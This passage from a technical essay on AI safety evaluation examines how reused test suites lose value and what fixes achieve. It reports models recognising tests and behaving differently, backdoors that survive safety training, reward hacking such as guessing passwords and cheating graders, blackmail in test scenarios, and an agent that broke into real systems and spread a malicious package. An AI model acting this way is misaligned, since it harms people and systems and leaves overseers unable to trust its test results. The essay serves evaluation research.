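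There are reasons to be cautious about this argument. Kovařík and colleagues call their models simplified illustrations, and in 2025 they knew of no case in which deception initiated by an AI had made a test fail and caused significant harm. Current models also seem bad at deliberately acting at a low rate, which is one of the skills involved. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to take some harmless action, such as using a variable named "foo", in 1% of its replies. When the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for creating one, the model took the action in some replies, but fewer than 1%. In three settings without that help, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts per setting, and neither did the other models that Anthropic tested in those settings. So a model would have trouble deliberately failing once in 1,000 tasks. The experiment offers no reassurance about a model that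 waits for a sign of deployment before failing, because that strategy takes no randomness.

### Does repeated testing increase recognition?

Repeated testing can select for models that recognise tests, even if nobody trains them on the tests. Suppose a developer draws candidates at random from a large pool. One in 1,000 never fails. Another 1 in 1,000 fails 1% of the time in deployment but recognises 99% of tests and never fails those. The rest fail 1% of the time and recognise no tests. A candidate of this last kind has about two chances in a billion of passing all 2,000 test scenarios, while one that recognises tests has an 82% chance. The first candidate to pass is therefore safe only about 55% of the time.

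The developer in this example needs only one-bit feedback, and would get the same result by drawing a fresh suite of the same kind for every candidate. But selection on this scale requires candidates that differ greatly in how well they recognise tests, and successive versions of one model probably differ much less.

Training is a more likely cause. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers couldn't rule out that greater awareness of being tested explained part of the fall. A later study from the same two organisations, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), examines an increase in reasoning about being tested and notes that this awareness has already influenced the results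 of alignment tests. The change in Sonnet 4.5's internal features during alignment training fits the same pattern.

Heidari and colleagues could track test awareness through training more closely because the developers of the open Olmo models had published versions from several stages. In the base model, before any training as an assistant, a probe could already distinguish tests from real use. Its accuracy rose after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then stayed roughly the same. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of replies with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% to 3.4% with supervised fine-tuning and reached 6.1% in the final reasoning model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.5% to 3.7% with fine-tuning and ended at 3.2%.

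Anthropic found no large increase in how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader during reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and receives scores, even though this stage seems the most likely to teach a model about graders. At the start, the model mentioned a grader in most of its long programming tasks, although the prompts hadn't mentioned one, and the rate stayed fairly constant among tasks of the same type and length. In training tasks related to alignment, the rate was around 5% at the end. These figures measure reasoning about a grader during training, which isn't the same as recognising a safety test, but they count against the idea that every round of scoring makes a model more aware.

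The clearest increases in test awareness are between successive releases. Sonnet 5 stated its awareness more often than its predecessors did. The share of audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, which by itself would reduce the effective size of a 2,000-test suite only from 1,300 to 1,140 tests. But Mythos 5.1 stated its awareness in Anthropic's audit about as often as earlier models did. None of these comparisons follows a single safety suite through successive rounds of testing, so they can't separate the effect of reusing tests from the effects of more capable models or different training data.

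A model can also recognise a test that has been published. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a public test of finding information on the web, and decrypted its answers. Models can learn about safety tests from text on the web too. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) argues that developers should remove details of tests, training tasks and oversight from the text that potentially dangerous models learn from. The argument is mostly conceptual, and Cam wants more experiments before making a formal recommendation.

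Recognition that grows in this way would wear out a developer's test suite differently from the reuse described in the theory. If q rose from 90% to 99% over several releases, a suite of 2,000 scenarios would fall in value from 200 tests to 20. Limiting feedback to one bit wouldn't prevent this if the model had learned from other suites, its training or the web how to recognise tests.

### The cost of realistic tests

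A developer can make tests harder to recognise by making them more like real use, but an agent then needs real tools or convincing copies of them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents further accidents of this kind but gives an agent one more clue that it is in a test.

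Williams and colleagues describe the same dilemma. An unreleased model that acts on live systems could leak information or damage files during the test meant to predict such harm. They had another model imitate the tools in replays of coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared each simulated continuation with the original and tried to pick the real one. With the basic simulator, the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could use the original session, a matching copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A more capable model might still detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

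Anthropic also bases some of its audit scenarios on real sessions from inside the company. It does this sparingly because too many could narrow the audit to particular situations, and because a session that one model wrote doesn't look like the next model's own work.

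## What changes when failures are fixed instead of the model being discarded?

When a model fails a few scenarios, developers usually make a fix and run the suite again rather than discard the model. The fix may change the model, its training or its safeguards. The theory of adaptive data analysis may still apply, although it describes an analyst who chooses among models rather than one who repairs them.

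The theory of adaptive data analysis allows for repairs. Each query can depend on the earlier answers in any way, and in safety testing each new model is a query. The proofs therefore hold whether the developer took the next model from a list or made it by retraining the last one. For example, if a developer learns only that a model failed, responds with more general safety training, and stops at the first clean pass, the bound for one-bit feedback still applies.

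That bound stops being useful under itemised feedback, because the developer can train the next model on exactly the scenarios the last one failed.

### Discarding a model or training it to pass

In MacDermott's 2025 example, a developer discards every model that fails a test and tries another idea. MacDermott assumes that 10% of the ideas produce an aligned model, that 90% of aligned models pass the test, and that 90% of misaligned models fail it. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer has to train about 5.6 models on average to get one that passes.

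Now suppose the developer trains a single model and penalises it for failing the test. In the example, a small change can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes, and training would probably find that change. The model would then pass, but its chance of being aligned would still be 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is MacDermott's judgement about what training would do.

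He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. This works well on strangers stopped in the street, but not if the sentence is announced in advance, because anyone can look up the translation.

Real development falls between the two. MacDermott accepts that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so they can overfit to a test even if they never train on it. He expects this to be a much smaller problem than training on the test, which agrees with the evidence from image recognition and Kaggle.

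MacDermott's critics pointed out that the ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none does. If developers then discard models until one passes, its overall chance of being aligned stays at 10%, because some model eventually passes either way. The number of failures still matters, since a model that passes at the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, while one that passes after two failures has only about a 1% chance. MacDermott agreed that testing helps only if some ideas work and others don't. He doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy, so he still expected a test to be useful.

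He also conceded that the method does little when aligned models are very rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance to 2%. Several independent tests would help. In the original example, a second test as good as the first would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, although the developer would need about 11 models on average to get one that passed both.

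A more basic objection is that training on a test can make a model better. Bayes' rule in odds form separates the two effects:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass).

Training on the test shrinks the ratio in brackets, perhaps to 1, but it may improve the odds before the test. If training made the test worthless in MacDermott's example, it would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to over 50% to beat discarding. That is a large increase, but discarding models is expensive. A developer who can afford only three training runs has a 55% chance that all three models will fail, and may do better by improving one of them. The choice depends on how much of the real problem the training removes.

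### How much of the problem a fix removes

Let g be the share of deployment failures that a fix removes. It is close to 1 when the fix removes the underlying cause, and close to 0 when the fix only teaches the model the right behaviour in the scenarios it failed.

In the running example, a model with a failure rate p of 1% fails about 20 of the 2,000 scenarios. The developer trains it until it handles all 20. The old suite now shows no failures, whatever g is, while the failure rate in deployment is

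(1 − g)p.

To find out what the fix did, the developer needs a second suite that is sealed, meaning that the people who train or fix the model never see its scenarios or transcripts. The table applies if the sealed suite has 2,000 scenarios drawn at random from deployment and the model can't tell them from real use.

| Share of failures removed (g) | Failures on the old suite | Deployment failure rate | Expected failures on the sealed suite | Chance that the sealed suite shows none |
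|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1% | 2 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5% | 10 | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 20 | about 2 in a billion |

A sealed suite of this size easily detects a fix that did nothing, but it gives only a rough estimate of g. Ten failures are compatible with a deployment rate from 0.24% to 0.92%, so the fix could have removed between 8% and 76% of the failures. Zero failures would mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.15% and that the fix removed at least 85% of them.

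If g is 0, the developer has exhausted the old suite in one round. Overfitting through scores alone takes far longer. On the test of 2,000 yes-or-no questions, the voting attack gains only 5 to 7 points in 100 rounds. An attacker who sees exact scores could learn every answer by changing one guess at a time and checking whether the score rises, but this takes about 2,000 rounds, compared with one round for an attacker who is told which answers were wrong.

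Transcripts of failures make memorisation possible, but they also allow better fixes. A developer who knows only that the model fails 1% of the time can't tell whether it leaks passwords or flatters its users, so they can't look for the cause. Hiding the failures protects the test suite, but it may also lower g.

### Training on near copies of the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared several ways of fixing one known failure. The test put a model in charge of tasks at an invented organisation and gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

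Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which was to train on similar scenarios. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it hadn't taken the harmful option. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect rules, and deleted the instruction before training. Training on these transcripts, which contained more reasoning about ethics, worked much better.

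The last fix used quite different data, conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, so the model never has to act on its own. The table gives the amount of training data in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Training data | Amount | Harmful actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, harmful option avoided | 30 million tokens | 15% |
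| Similar scenarios, better reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, better reasoning, more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the largest set of similar scenarios removed about 95% of the failures on the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training on similar scenarios did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, so g was close to zero for misbehaviour more broadly. The model trained on advice got the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit. The audits aren't a random sample of real use, so they can't give an exact value of g for deployment.

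None of these models had trained on the test scenarios themselves. A new, unseen set of blackmail and sabotage scenarios would probably have given the same reassuring 1%. Keeping a test suite sealed is therefore not enough if its scenarios are like those in the training data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from it in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Training on near copies of the test may also help explain why Haiku 4.5 so often recognised Anthropic's blackmail scenarios as tests.

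Kutasov and colleagues found that the content of the advice mattered far more than its quantity. To make the data, Claude drafted an answer to each user and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, harmful actions rose from 1% to 19%. In another experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after the researchers trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the documents persisted when the researchers trained smaller models further with reinforcement learning.

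Anthropic reports a similar result for "model spec midtraining", an extra stage of training before alignment fine-tuning. After this stage, fine-tuning on simple single-exchange conversations also improved behaviour in blackmail tests, where an agent handles a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced.

These results are better evidence of a high g than the same scores would be after training on similar scenarios. A model that has only learned to give advice can't have memorised how to behave as an email agent, so the test still works as a holdout. Kutasov and colleagues used test scores to compare many versions of their data, but that is ordinary adaptive reuse, which usually does limited damage.

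### Failures that return with the right cue

A fix can also remove a failure in most situations but leave it intact in a few. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, the "sleeper agents" of 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger, and found that standard safety fine-tuning didn't remove them.

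Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that something similar can happen when nobody chooses a trigger. The paper starts from a known effect called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair such models with further training on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary, helpful conversation. The retrained models could look aligned on the standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" But even after 10,000 examples, they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained a cue related to code, such as a request to write the answer as a Python string.

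Mixing good data with the bad from the start had the same weakness. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding cue and less than 0.4% of the time without it. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

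The remedies often eliminated misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduced it on prompts with the cue, so g was well above zero for ordinary use. Suppose 1% of real requests contain the cue and the model fails 22% of those, for a deployment failure rate of 0.22%. A sealed suite of 2,000 random requests would show four or five failures on average, while 2,000 standard questions would show none.

A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't learn to behave badly in general. Anthropic has used the method in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculating prompt could trigger the bad behaviour, as could harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on answers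 that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

The gap peralice found between Fable 5.2's behaviour in honeypots and in an ordinary programming task could have a similar origin. In some of the honeypot runs that the grader flagged as cheating, the model had misstated the numbers its own code used, but the runs looked so honest that peralice first suspected a bug. This small experiment doesn't show whether training on honeypots caused the gap.

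### The guessed passwords

Sometimes a developer can trace a failure to its source in the training data. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some of its computer-use environments, in which the model practises operating a desktop, rewarded destructive actions. A small fraction of the tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. The model could earn a reward by guessing common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases, it created new access keys to get around the login.

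Staff found the problem by reading transcripts fairly early in the run. They then built a new evaluation from environments that hadn't shown the problem in training. All the released Claude models they tested tried to obtain credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 hacked the environment in more serious ways in about 20% of attempts.

Anthropic concluded that the behaviour had spread well beyond the tasks that rewarded it. It is harder to tell from the evaluation how much this training run contributed, because the older models also scored 100%.

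A wider audit found other forms of cheating that training had rewarded, such as searching for files with the answers. Anthropic tested for these in unfamiliar tasks, and Mythos 5.1 cheated in around 15% of them. About half of the computer-use environments either rewarded cheating or made it easy. Anthropic temporarily removed these environments from future training runs and added new ones that discourage cheating.

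The company's quality checks had missed the problem because it had tested the environments with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks, and it hadn't rechecked old environments after improving the checks. It has since found that weaker models can discover more of these hacks with much more computing time and better instructions.

Removing faulty rewards works differently from training a model to leave login screens alone. If those rewards taught the behaviour, removing them should prevent it in many kinds of task, including some that no test covers. But the behaviour could also have other sources, and the true g will only become visible in later models.

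The fix also came too late to change the results for Mythos 5.1, which still guessed passwords in the final evaluation. The published figures are more trustworthy as a result, because nobody had trained the model to pass this test. The next model's figures will be harder to interpret, because a fall from 100% could overstate the improvement if the new training environments resemble the evaluation, as happened with the blackmail scenarios. Anthropic says that, unless marked otherwise, its alignment evaluations don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. That separation protects against memorised scenarios, but less well against training on the same kind of situation.

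### Learning what the test is about

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study developers who train towards the evaluated task. A task is a whole type of problem, and a model's score is its true average over every problem of that type. The developer can raise this score only by making the model better at the task, not by having it memorise items. But a model has limited capacity, so a developer who knows which tasks will be evaluated will neglect the others.

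Truong and colleagues distinguish overfitting to a fixed set of items, which Blum and Hardt addressed, from a developer learning what the items are about. Adaptive data analysis protects against the overfitting but not against this learning, because a fresh sample of the same tasks would give the same high score.

They measure the harm by how far the developer's model falls short of the best model for society. Suppose N tasks matter in total, the evaluator reveals k of them in each round, and the developer starts with an accurate idea of which tasks matter. After t rounds, the shortfall is at most

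4B · kt / (kt + N),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any one task. The shortfall can never exceed B, so the bound says nothing once the developer has seen more than a third as many tasks as exist. With 400 tasks, this takes about 133 rounds if the evaluator reveals one task per round, but only five rounds if it reveals 32.

This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that any harm will occur. Truong and colleagues therefore ran a simulation based on 48 AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam. It had 400 tasks that drew on eight skills, but the evaluator's tasks covered only four of those skills. The shortfall grew each round, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator kept adding tasks for the skills it had missed, the shortfall rose at first and then fell. The losses in the simulation were small. Also, a developer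 who wants to fix a safety problem may not respond to incentives as the game assumes.

Adaptive data analysis still applies to a risk of itemised feedback that remains after the developer has forgotten the individual scenarios. Anyone who reads 20 failing transcripts learns what kinds of situation the test suite contains, and may focus the next round of safety training on them.

Evaluators can correct the imbalance only if they discover what their tests miss. After largely fixing the original blackmail behaviour, Anthropic published a follow-up in which researchers explored other simulated workplaces and found four more types of failure in frontier models. Examples included altering records and hiding a change to a program. These failures may have been unrelated to the blackmail fix, but the old test could not have revealed them.

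Real incidents also expose gaps. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of its tests had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution, and the company has since added one that does. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

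The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the fall in these actions may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic also tested for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its actions are real. Adding more alignment environments to training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation, which is better evidence that the fix generalises. However, the company could not find a single root cause, and it expects its tests to still have other gaps.

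## What can a clean result show after a software fix?

Software engineers have studied cycles of testing and fixing since the early 1970s. Their reliability growth models use the record of a program's failures and repairs to estimate how reliable it has become. Each time the program fails, an engineer finds the fault, corrects it and restarts the program.

These models usually assume that every run uses fresh inputs typical of real use, so no test becomes less informative through reuse. They show how much evidence a clean result provides when the only complication is that the software has been fixed.

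### Equal faults

The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 is one of the earliest. It assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at random at the same rate φ, and that each fix removes exactly one. Fixes never add new faults, as *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) notes in its list of the assumptions. While the program is running towards its i-th failure, its failure rate is

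λᵢ = (N − i + 1)φ.

The failure rate falls by the same step φ with each fix and reaches zero after N fixes. An analyst can use the times between failures to estimate N, and therefore how many faults remain.

The model's predictions for real programs were too optimistic in almost every data set that Littlewood and Sofer analysed in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*. For one program, the estimate of N equalled the number of faults already fixed at every point from the 25th failure to the 38th, which implied that no faults remained even though the program kept failing. A better estimation method helped in every case, but the predictions were usually still too optimistic. Littlewood and Sofer blamed the assumption that all faults are equally large.

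### Large faults come first

Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, had already proposed a model without that assumption. A fault that causes failures often will probably show itself early, so engineers tend to fix the large faults first, and later fixes bring smaller gains. In Littlewood's model, each fault's rate is a random draw from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. If a fault hasn't appeared after testing for a time t, its expected rate is

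α / (β + t).

This shrinks as t grows, so confidence in the program rises while it runs without failure, as well as after each fix. *Littlewood's model in software reliability* (1995) calls this way of assigning rates rather ad hoc, but there is good evidence that faults differ greatly in size.

In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 11% and then to 0.26% as engineers removed bugs. The next three fixes lowered it only to 0.21%, 0.12% and 0.08%. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system that became less than four times as reliable after almost 12 times as much testing. It also cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

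### Ten large faults and a hundred small ones

Suppose a model has ten common faults that each cause a failure in 0.1% of cases, and a hundred rare faults that each cause one in 0.0001%. If no two faults affect the same case, the total failure rate is 1% + 0.01%, or 1.01%. A test suite of 2,000 random cases would produce about 20 failures, nearly all from the common faults. Each common fault has an 86% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 0.2% for each rare one.

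The developer finds and fixes all ten large faults, perhaps with the help of a second fresh suite. The failure rate drops to 0.01%, a cut of about 99%. The chance that another 2,000 fresh tests come out clean is then

(1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%,

although 100 of the 110 faults are still there. An analyst who assumed equal faults would infer from a 99% drop after ten fixes that the model had started with 10.1 faults and now had practically none.

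In a service with 10 million conversations a day, the fix would cut failures from 101,000 a day to 1,000, which is real progress. The clean pass also supports the usual 3/n bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, because the tests are fresh.

However, the developer now gets far fewer warnings, because failures turn up once in 10,000 tests instead of about once in 100. Each failure leads to a fix that removes only 1% of the remaining failure rate, so halving that rate would take about 690,000 tests.

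Whether this matters depends on what the small faults do. If all failures are equally bad, the fixes have removed 99% of the harm. But suppose the large faults make the model rude, the small ones make it help someone build a weapon, and one dangerous reply is as bad as 10,000 rude ones. Before the fixes, a million conversations would contain 10,000 rude replies and 100 dangerous ones, equal in harm to 1,010,000 rude replies. Fixing the rudeness removes only about 1% of that harm. It could even increase the total harm if the developer had been holding the model back only because of the rude replies.

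### Why testing can't demonstrate very low rates

Some software has to be far more reliable than this. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion, which means about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

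Growth models extrapolate the trend in a program's failure rate as engineers fix faults, but they don't remove the need for long testing, because engineers can't fix a fault until it appears. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs, assuming that each fix multiplies the failure rate by a constant factor. For the program whose rate started at 98%, the factor was about a quarter, so the model would predict the required reliability after 23 fixes. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

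Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from failure-free running. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer has no other evidence about it, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. If we count tests instead of hours, a model with 2,000 clean tests has an even chance of handling the next 2,000 cases without a failure, but only about a 0.02% chance of handling the next 10 million.

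An observer can claim more by starting with stronger beliefs, but those beliefs also need evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, well short of the near-certainty a one-in-a-billion claim requires. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the most pessimistic conclusion across a range of starting beliefs, so an assessor doesn't have to rely on just one.

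Combining several programs doesn't solve the problem either. If three separately written programs each failed on one input in a million, independently of one another, a system that followed the majority would fail on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often versions fail together requires as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

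Cheaper computing has changed part of this argument. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that engineers could now run very extensive tests in simulation. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the test can correctly judge each answer. Simulation errors also affected OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because the evidence an assessor can collect depends on the system.

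### Repairs that fail or do harm

Real fixes don't always work. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) credits Goel and Okumoto with the first model of imperfect debugging, in which each fix has only some probability of removing the fault. A fix that introduces a new fault is harder to model, because there is no limit to how much damage the new fault could do. Littlewood and Strigini report that the reliability of some large systems levels off after a long history of fixes, when another fix is as likely to make the software worse as to improve it.

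The example with 110 faults shows how this can happen. Suppose every fix has a one-in-1,000 chance of introducing a new fault that affects 0.1% of cases. On average, each fix then adds 0.0001% to the failure rate. Fixing a large fault removes 1,000 times that much, but fixing a small one removes only as much as the fix adds on average. Fixing the small faults could still be worthwhile if they are catastrophic and the new ones are likely to be mild.

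### Evidence from before the fix

Engineers also have to decide how much weight to give test results from before a fix. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem after discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To show with 99% confidence that such software fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, testers need 4,602 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software fails in one of them, engineers must fix the fault and start a new test.

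Repeating the same test after every fix is too lenient, because a program with unlimited attempts will eventually pass even if nobody fixes anything. Littlewood and Wright instead add the old and new results together, as if the fix had changed nothing. If the program fails on the 1,000th emergency, the repaired version must handle 5,635 more without a failure. If it fails on the 4,602nd, the repaired version must handle 2,033 more. They don't assume the fix made the program safer, because the fault it removed may have been tiny. They acknowledge that their rule isn't cautious enough if a fix can introduce a serious new fault.

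Evidence about the old version can make an assessor too optimistic about the new one, even when the new one is certainly no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen when the assessor starts with the same beliefs about the new version as about the old one, which may seem cautious, and then updates them after a clean test.

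For example, suppose the old version is equally likely to never fail or to fail 1% of the time. The new version also never fails in the first case, and fails 0.1% of the time in the second. Passing 2,000 fresh tests would reduce the chance that the old version fails 1% of the time to about two in a billion, but would still leave a 12% chance that the new version fails 0.1% of the time. A clean pass is less reassuring for the new version because its failures, if it has any, are rarer and so harder to detect.

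An old version's record may therefore save little testing. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. The assessor needs 100,000 clean tests to claim a failure rate of about 0.011%, while a standard calculation that ignores the old version would require about 40,000.

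### What old tests can still do

Engineers also rerun old tests after each change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. This is called regression testing. Littlewood and Wright expect it to catch a fix that didn't work. A test can still catch these problems after it has become useless for estimating the failure rate, because a failure still shows that something is wrong.

Old tests can also reveal new faults. If a change introduces a fault that affects a random 1% of cases, about 20 of 2,000 old scenarios will show it, however often the developer has used them. This doesn't hold for scenarios the developer trained the model on, because the model may keep passing those.

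### Models don't have separate faults

Growth models treat a program as a collection of faults that engineers can remove one at a time. An engineer can often find the line of code that caused a failure and change it without changing the rest. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusts together. A developer may have no way to tell whether two failures come from the same fault, so N, the number of faults, may not have a definite value. Some hand-written AI doesn't fit this picture either. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) points out that planning programs can fail even after engineers have removed every bug, because of the way such programs work.

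One training change can also alter many behaviours, as when training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. This could make a fix better or worse than growth models predict. If the 110 faults share a cause, a single change to training might remove the small ones along with the large ones. But the training that removes the large faults might also double the failure rate of every small one. The total failure rate would then fall by 98%, and there would be a 67% chance of seeing no failures in 2,000 fresh tests. If the small faults are the ones that help people build weapons, the total harm would almost double.

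Littlewood and Strigini accept a series of small improvements as evidence of reliability only if the parts of a system interact in simple, well-understood ways. Even in a mechanical structure, reinforcing one part can shift the strain to another that can't bear it. They recommend keeping safety monitors as independent of the main system as possible.

A developer who changes only a separate filter comes closer to meeting this condition, because earlier tests of the unfiltered model still apply. If the developer retrains the model instead, those results apply to the new model only to the extent that the developer can show that retraining left its other behaviour unchanged.

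## Which methods for protecting a reused test set still work?

Methods from adaptive data analysis protect a test set by limiting what each answer reveals, either by adding noise to it or by keeping it short. AI developers also renew their tests, replay real conversations, and try their tests on models they have deliberately made to misbehave. Each method helps with some of the problems posed by rare failures, models that recognise tests, and targeted fixes, but none solves all three.

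### Noisy answers

Noise like Thresholdout's can easily hide a rare failure. In a suite of 2,000 scenarios, one failure changes the failure rate by 0.05 percentage points, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 point is as large as the effect of 20 failures. Suppose the developer rejects a model when its noisy failure rate is above a cut-off, set so that a perfect model is rejected only 5% of the time. A bad model would then have to fail about 66 scenarios, or 3.3% of the suite, for the developer to have a 95% chance of rejecting it, whereas one failure would be enough without noise.

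Choosing a different kind of noise doesn't solve this, because differential privacy itself limits how much one scenario can matter, to a factor of e^ε in the probability of any answer. If a model fails exactly one scenario, replacing that scenario with one the model handles gives a clean suite. With ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of rejecting a perfect model, the chance of rejecting a model with one failure can therefore be at most 5.5%. With k failures, the factor is at most e^(kε). Going from a 5% chance to a 95% chance requires a factor of 19, so the model needs at least

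k = ln(19)/ε

failures, which is 30 when ε is 0.1.

Privacy also weakens as answers accumulate. If the developer splits a total ε of 1 equally over 100 rounds, each answer gets 0.01, and a model has to fail 295 scenarios, or about 15%, before the developer can reliably detect the failures. More careful accounting lowers this number, but it stays far above one.

Noise does much less harm in a large suite. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% fails about 200 times in 200,000 random cases, so noise as large as 20 failures matters little. But a developer who can collect that many random cases can often collect new ones for the next model, and so doesn't need the noise.

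Noise also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, and it's useless once the developer reads a failing transcript, because the transcript shows one scenario in full.

### An open suite and a sealed suite

One-bit feedback suits rare failures better, because a single failure still counts. A developer who never sees the scenarios also can't tailor a fix to them. But a developer who learns only that a model failed doesn't know what to fix.

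Competition organisers limit overfitting by keeping several sets of questions. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal describes a public set for building systems, a private set for the running leaderboard, and another private set for the final result. The last set is necessary because participants can overfit to the leaderboard even if they learn only whether they did better than before. Gal also recommends that different people design a safety test and search for attacks on the model. Otherwise, someone whose job is to find the most harmful behaviour could tune their attacks on the final test questions, which would exaggerate the risk.

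A developer can use the same arrangement for safety. They find and fix failures with an open suite, whose transcripts anyone may read, and run a sealed suite only when deciding whether to release the model. If the model fails a test in the sealed suite, it is hard to decide what to do next.

Suppose a first model fails a sealed suite of 2,000 random scenarios, and its replacement passes every scenario still in the suite. For each response, the table gives the highest failure rate the replacement could plausibly have, with 95% confidence, calculated with the clean-pass formula from earlier.

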